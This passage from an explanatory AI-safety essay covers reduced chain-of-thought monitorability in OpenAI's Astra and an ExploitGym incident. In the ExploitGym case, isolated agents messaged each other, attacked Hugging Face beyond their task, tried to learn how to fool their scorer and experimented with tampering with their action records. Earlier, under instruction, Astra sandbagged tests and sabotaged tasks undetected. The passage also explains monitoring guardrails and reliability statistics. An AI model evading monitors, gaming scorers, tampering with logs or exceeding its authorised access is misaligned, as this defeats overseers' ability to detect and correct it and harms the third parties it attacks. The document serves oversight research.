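OpenAI reported a change in this direction when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's "monitorability" has decreased relative to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's fuller report, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The report also says that monitorability was lower for most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability"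 has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Forkast, a news site, reports a success rate of 60.9%, up from 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text.

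These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show that it can do so, not that it tends to. OpenAI also says Astra is better aligned than Sol, and reports that it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is good news if the flags don't depend much on reading the model's reasoning. If they do, some of the drop could be due to weaker detection, since a monitor that catches half as much of the same misbehaviour also raises half as many flags. OpenAI's results on whether Astra stays within its authorised limits are more reassuring on this point where they rely only on its actions.

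OpenAI concluded that developers need ways of auditing a model that go beyond its chain of thought. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* cites a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that had already called such monitoring valuable but "fragile". Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra reportedly uses a design called a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly before it writes anything. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts said they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

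### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into software by exploiting one specified flaw. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

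The agents in ExploitGym look more like systems that wanted to pass the test by whatever means they could find than like the concealing system of the earlier calculation or a system with the intended goal. They must have recognised ExploitGym as a test, since they spent much of their time discussing how to pass it, and the concealing system would then have behaved well. A system with the intended goal would have followed its instructions to use only the specified flaw, and many of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

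Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) considers two main answers. The agents may have been looking for solutions to their tasks, or they may have wanted to understand the scorer, the program that decided whether they had passed. METR concludes that the attack seemed primarily motivated by understanding the scorer.

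Answers would have been of little use to many of the agents. An agent passed a task by submitting a "flag", data meant to prove that it had broken in, and the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Many were also confident that their own task couldn't be solved in the intended way, which is true of a good number of the benchmark's tasks. An agent that only wanted the answer should therefore have submitted its flag and stopped.

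The agents carried on because, after reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they wanted to learn how it worked in order to fool it. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flag. An observer who knew how the scorer worked, but not what the agents believed about it, would have found the attack very hard to explain.

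The agents' written reasoning points the same way, though less clearly. METR used AI models to label the motives that 100 agents expressed as they joined the attack at its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
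| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents mentioned both of the main motives (97 agents in one row and 89 in the next), so these counts do little to distinguish between the motives. When METR had a model pick each agent's primary motive, the model chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. Even this split understates the ambiguity. Records of earlier attempts could contain a solution and show how the scorer had treated it, so an agent with either motive would probably look for them.

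METR says it didn't have time to check these labels carefully. It had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model made a number of mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Other copies of it made up about 5% of the agents involved in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators.

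On the other hand, we have some reason to trust the agents' written reasoning in this case. METR found no sign that they tried to disguise it, although many wanted to tamper with the record of their actions and at least 7% of the transcripts contained small experiments in doing so. The agents apparently didn't expect the scorer to read their reasoning, so they had less reason to write down false motives. The coverage was also good, since METR estimates that its transcripts included a bit over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on their message board.

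The finding that the scorer mattered more than the answers is therefore fairly well supported for the group as a whole, mainly because it explains why agents that already had their flags kept going. The 60% and 30% figures are much less certain. For individual agents, there may be no clear answer, because METR found that many had no definite idea of how the attack would help and just hoped to find something interesting to share.

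The agents also wanted to understand the scorer only as a means to some further goal, presumably passing their own tasks. But some took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances, in order to gather information for the others. This would be stronger evidence that they cared about the others if many of them hadn't believed they would fail anyway. They thought the scorer would disqualify them for having already seen the flag, so they had little to lose. One agent that still expected to pass planned such an experiment, then called it off because it judged the risk to its own result too high.

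Another possible explanation is that some agents may have been treating requests from other agents as instructions. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's argument that a full investigation should ask whether agents would do worse things under different circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Both questions were outside the scope of this investigation.

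To separate some of these motives, researchers could give an agent a task it can solve, let it read other agents' requests for help, and make helping lower its own score. An agent that cares only about its score should ignore the requests, while one that wants to help the group should sometimes help anyway. Researchers could also vary whether the agent's instructions allow cooperation, to see whether it was just doing as it was told. METR couldn't try anything like this on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and closed it to researchers.

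## What can be concluded about behaviour when the goal stays unknown

Someone who can't determine an agent's goal may still be able to predict what it will do. The two observers who disagreed about goals A and D could do so whenever somebody was watching. The simplest way to predict behaviour is to ignore goals and count failures.

### Counting failures

Suppose an agent has completed n tasks without a failure, and each task has the same unknown chance of failing, independently of the others. If we began by spreading our probability evenly over all possible failure rates, the probability that the next task fails is

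1 / (n + 2)

This is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. After 998 clean tasks, it gives the next one a one in a thousand chance of failing.

Statisticians also use a "rule of three", which needs no prior. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p is higher than about 3/n. (The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20.) So 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, in the sense that any higher rate would have made such a clean record improbable. The probability that the rate is below 3/n need not be 95%, because it depends on a prior. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean tasks.

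Both results describe a single task, but people usually want to know about many. With Laplace's prior, after n clean tasks, the probability that the next m are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After a million clean tasks, the next one has about a one in a million chance of failing, but the chance that the next million are all clean is about one half.

### The least favourable prior

Laplace's even spread is one of many possible priors, and an engineer approving shutdown software for a nuclear reactor may not want to depend on it. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues developed an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer states only the beliefs she can support with evidence, then calculates what follows from the least favourable prior consistent with them.

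For example, suppose she can support a 50% probability that the software has no faults at all, and nothing more. She then sees 1,000 clean uses. The least favourable prior puts the other 50% on a single failure rate x, so the probability that the next 1,000 uses are also clean is

[0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − x)²⁰⁰⁰] / [0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁰]

If x were high, the software would almost certainly have failed already, so the clean record practically rules out a high x. If x is tiny, the software probably won't fail in the next 1,000 uses either. The worst case is an x of about 0.0009, which gives a probability of 0.83 that the software gets through those uses without failing. She can therefore claim at least 83%, however she spread the other 50% of her prior. For the next 10,000 uses the lowest probability is 0.60, and for an unlimited future it is 0.5, the prior she started with.

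Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a single failure would reduce the worst case in this example to zero. The failure proves that the software has faults, and the assessor never said how unreliable faulty software might be. To claim anything after a failure, she needs some evidence about that too.

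Salako and Muhammad also calculated how much extra testing a more cautious assessor needs. To be 99% sure that the next 46 uses will be clean, someone with Laplace's prior needs to see 4,602 clean uses. An assessor who agrees with that prior only about the probabilities of three broad ranges of failure rates needs to see between 39,294 and 46,861, depending on where the ranges begin and end. They note that it's often infeasible to run enough tests for software that has to be extremely reliable.

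Laplace's rule, the rule of three and conservative inference all assume that future use resembles the trials. An agent with goal D breaks this assumption. Three million clean tests would show that it rarely fails in tests, but its failure rate when nobody is watching could be anything. The same is true of any system that can tell tests from real use.

Sampling from real use is a partial remedy. A company could randomly pick 3,000 of the tasks an agent finished last month and check each one. If it finds no failures, the failure rate for that month was probably below one in a thousand. Because the company picks the tasks after they are finished, the agent has no way to behave well only on the ones that will be checked. If the prospect of a check makes it behave well on every task, that is better still. But the reviewers have to be able to recognise a failure, and the agent might behave differently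 next month if it gets more authority. The method also suits only failures that the company can survive, because at a million tasks a month, a rate just below one in a thousand still allows almost a thousand failures.

### Predicting choices in a new environment

When the environment changes, a record of failures is not enough, and we need assumptions about how the agent makes decisions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far such assumptions can take us. Their main results assume that:

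- The agent behaves as if it has a model of what causes what, and makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
- Its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where we have observed it.
- We can observe the utility, so we know what the agent is trying to achieve and how well each decision worked.

The third assumption means that we already know the goal. What we don't know is what the agent believes about the new environment.

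Their example is a medical AI choosing between a tablet and an injection. Of the patients observed so far, 40% have normal blood pressure. All of these recover with the injection, and half recover with the tablet. The hospital now plans to give every patient a second drug that makes their blood pressure normal. Which treatment will the AI choose?

The data cover only the 40% of patients whose blood pressure would have been normal anyway. Nobody has seen what happens when a drug normalises the blood pressure of the other 60%, so the AI might expect all of them to recover, or none, under either treatment. It could expect the injection to cure anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and the tablet anywhere from 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so we can't rule out the AI choosing either one, even though the injection seems the obvious answer.

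Suppose instead that 90% of patients already had normal blood pressure. If 80% of all patients had normal blood pressure and recovered when given the injection, and 30% had normal blood pressure and recovered when given the tablet, the range would be 80–90% for the injection and 30–40% for the tablet. We could then be certain that the AI wouldn't choose the tablet. Bellot and colleagues prove that no analysis of the same data can do better without further assumptions. Whenever the ranges overlap, there are two models that fit every observation and lead to opposite choices.

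They then relax the assumptions. The table shows how much better the AI might expect the injection to be than the tablet, where 1 means the injection cures everyone and the tablet cures nobody, and −1 means the reverse.

| What we assume | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| The AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| The AI has its own idea of health, which agrees with ours in at least 90% of the cases we count as healthy | −0.64 | 0.82 |
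| The AI's idea of health may have nothing to do with ours | −1 | 1 |

If the AI doesn't always pick the best option, we can rule out a choice only when another is better by some minimum margin. Observing the AI in several environments or knowing more about what causes what can narrow the range of choices it might make.

In the last row of the table, the goal stays unknown, so nothing we have observed rules out any choice. To get a useful bound, we first have to justify some link between what the agent wants and the results we can measure. The data can't supply that link for goals A and D.

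### A guardrail that assumes the worst plausible case

Even if we can't predict an agent's choices, we may be able to check each proposed action before anyone carries it out. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describe a guardrail that does this without first deciding which hypothesis is true. It has four steps:

1. Keep a posterior over all the hypotheses, updated on the data so far.
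2. For a proposed action, work out the probability of harm under each hypothesis.
3. Search for the most cautious hypothesis that is still plausible.
4. Treat its probability of harm as an upper bound, and refuse the action if the bound is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the action is to let the AI agent from the earlier examples run overnight unsupervised. We think this has a 0.1% chance of causing harm if the agent has goal A and a 50% chance if it has goal D. For an observer who gives A a probability of 0.8 and D a probability of 0.2, the average risk is about 10%. It is about 40% for an observer with the opposite probabilities, and about 0.6% for one who favours A by 99 to 1. If the threshold is 1%, only the third observer would approve the action based on average risk. But if all three consider D plausible, the guardrail uses the 50% figure for each of them and blocks the action.

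What counts as plausible depends on the data. If the observations are independent and no two hypotheses give them the same probabilities, the true hypothesis eventually becomes the most probable one and stays there. The guardrail can then pick the hypothesis for which

posterior × probability of harm

is highest. This product is at least as high for the hypothesis it picks as for the true one. Since the true hypothesis has the higher posterior (or they are the same hypothesis), the one it picks must give at least as high a probability of harm. So from some point on, the guardrail never underestimates the risk. However, the theorem doesn't say how many observations this takes, and it excludes pairs like A and D.

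A second result covers dependent observations and allows such pairs. The posterior of the true hypothesis may never approach one, but it's unlikely to fall to a small fraction of its prior. For any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that it never falls below δ times its prior is at least 1 − δ. For example, if D is true and had a prior of 0.1, taking δ = 0.05 gives at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.005.

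The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail always keeps the true hypothesis. When it does, the highest probability of harm among the kept hypotheses is at least as high as the true probability of harm. This guarantee doesn't require knowing whether the agent has goal A or goal D.

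The designer has to choose α without knowing which hypothesis is true, so she has to decide how low a prior she wants protection against. The true hypothesis must also have a positive prior. If it isn't on the list, a harmful action may be safe under every hypothesis that is.

Bengio and colleagues apply this to a guardrail that learns from records of harm. One hypothesis is that a record means harm occurred, and another is that it means only that somebody recorded harm. As long as the recording works, no data can change the relative odds of the two hypotheses. A guardrail that keeps both can block a first attempt to tamper with the records if tampering is harm under one of them.

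### The price in refused actions

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a very low α, the guardrail kept so many hypotheses that it refused almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned very little. With α close to 1, the guardrail refused few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the risk over all the hypotheses, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse.

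The guarantee is real but may require giving up a lot, and this small game doesn't show that the cautious guardrail is better than averaging. The game also shows that approving actions one at a time lets risk accumulate. If each action independently has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 25 actions have a 93% chance of causing at least one. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems, along with the difficulty of calculating posteriors for realistic sets of hypotheses.

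One possible remedy is to give the agent a mentor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers its most probable models of the world, enough to cover, say, 95% of its posterior, and plans for the worst of them. When the mentor's way of acting looks much better than this cautious plan, the agent is likely to let the mentor choose. If the true model is among those it started with, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. It can also be made very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. But nobody could run this agent as described, because the calculations are intractable.

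A guardrail built from a neural network might also have a goal of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to train such a network only to approximate the posterior on a fixed set of data, and never to reward it for what happens after people use its predictions. They then derive a limit on the risk that training goes wrong:

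P(dangerous predictor) ≤ share × enrichment

The share is the largest fraction of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training makes some more likely than others. The enrichment is the factor by which training might increase that fraction. If the share is one in a billion and the enrichment is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million.

The share is a count of possible systems, like those in the counting arguments about schemers, but here the count supports optimism. It also includes a term for the effect of training, which those arguments lack. The argument that this enrichment is small is that nothing in the training rewards harmful outcomes, but nobody has measured the enrichment. Bengio and colleagues also say that their guarantee is relative to the posterior, not to the truth. If the prior and the data miss a hazard, even a perfectly honest predictor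 will miss it.

### Believing a hypothesis and relying on a system

Whether to believe that an agent has goal A depends on priors and evidence, but the decision to rely on the agent also depends on what we stand to gain or lose.

Let p be the probability that the agent has goal D, B the benefit of using it if it has goal A, and L the loss if it has goal D. If these are the only possibilities and we want the best result on average, we should use the agent when

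(1 − p) × B > p × L

Suppose the probability p that the agent has goal D is 0.2, and the job is to sort email, with a benefit of 1 and a possible loss of 2. The left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.4, so it makes sense to use the agent. If the job is to manage the company's bank accounts, with the same p and benefit but a possible loss of 1,000, the right side is 200 and we should not use it.

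People who disagree about the goal can therefore agree about what to do. The observer who thinks D has a probability of 0.8 wouldn't let the agent sort email on these terms. But if having a person check its work cuts the possible loss to 0.1, even that observer should accept, since the expected gain of 0.2 is more than the expected loss of 0.08. An observer who puts D at only 0.01 should still keep the agent away from the bank accounts.

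The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because how much evidence they need before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever bears the consequences. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that settling on a probability is itself a way of accepting a hypothesis.

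Rudner was right that deciding when to stop collecting evidence means considering the stakes. But the seriousness of a poisoning doesn't make it more probable that the drug contains poison, so Jeffrey's division of labour seems right for the probabilities themselves.

Conservative methods are easy to misread as statements of what is probable. Salako and Muhammad stress that the assessor uses the least favourable prior to decide whether to accept the software, not to represent what she believes. She may privately think the software is much better than the worst case. Similarly, if a guardrail blocks the agent from running overnight, it doesn't follow that the agent probably has goal D.

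The opposite mistake is to treat successful reliance as evidence about the goal. If the agent has sorted email under supervision for ten years without a problem, its users were right to rely on it for that job, but the odds of A to D have not changed. Before giving it access to the bank accounts, they have to repeat the calculation with the larger loss.
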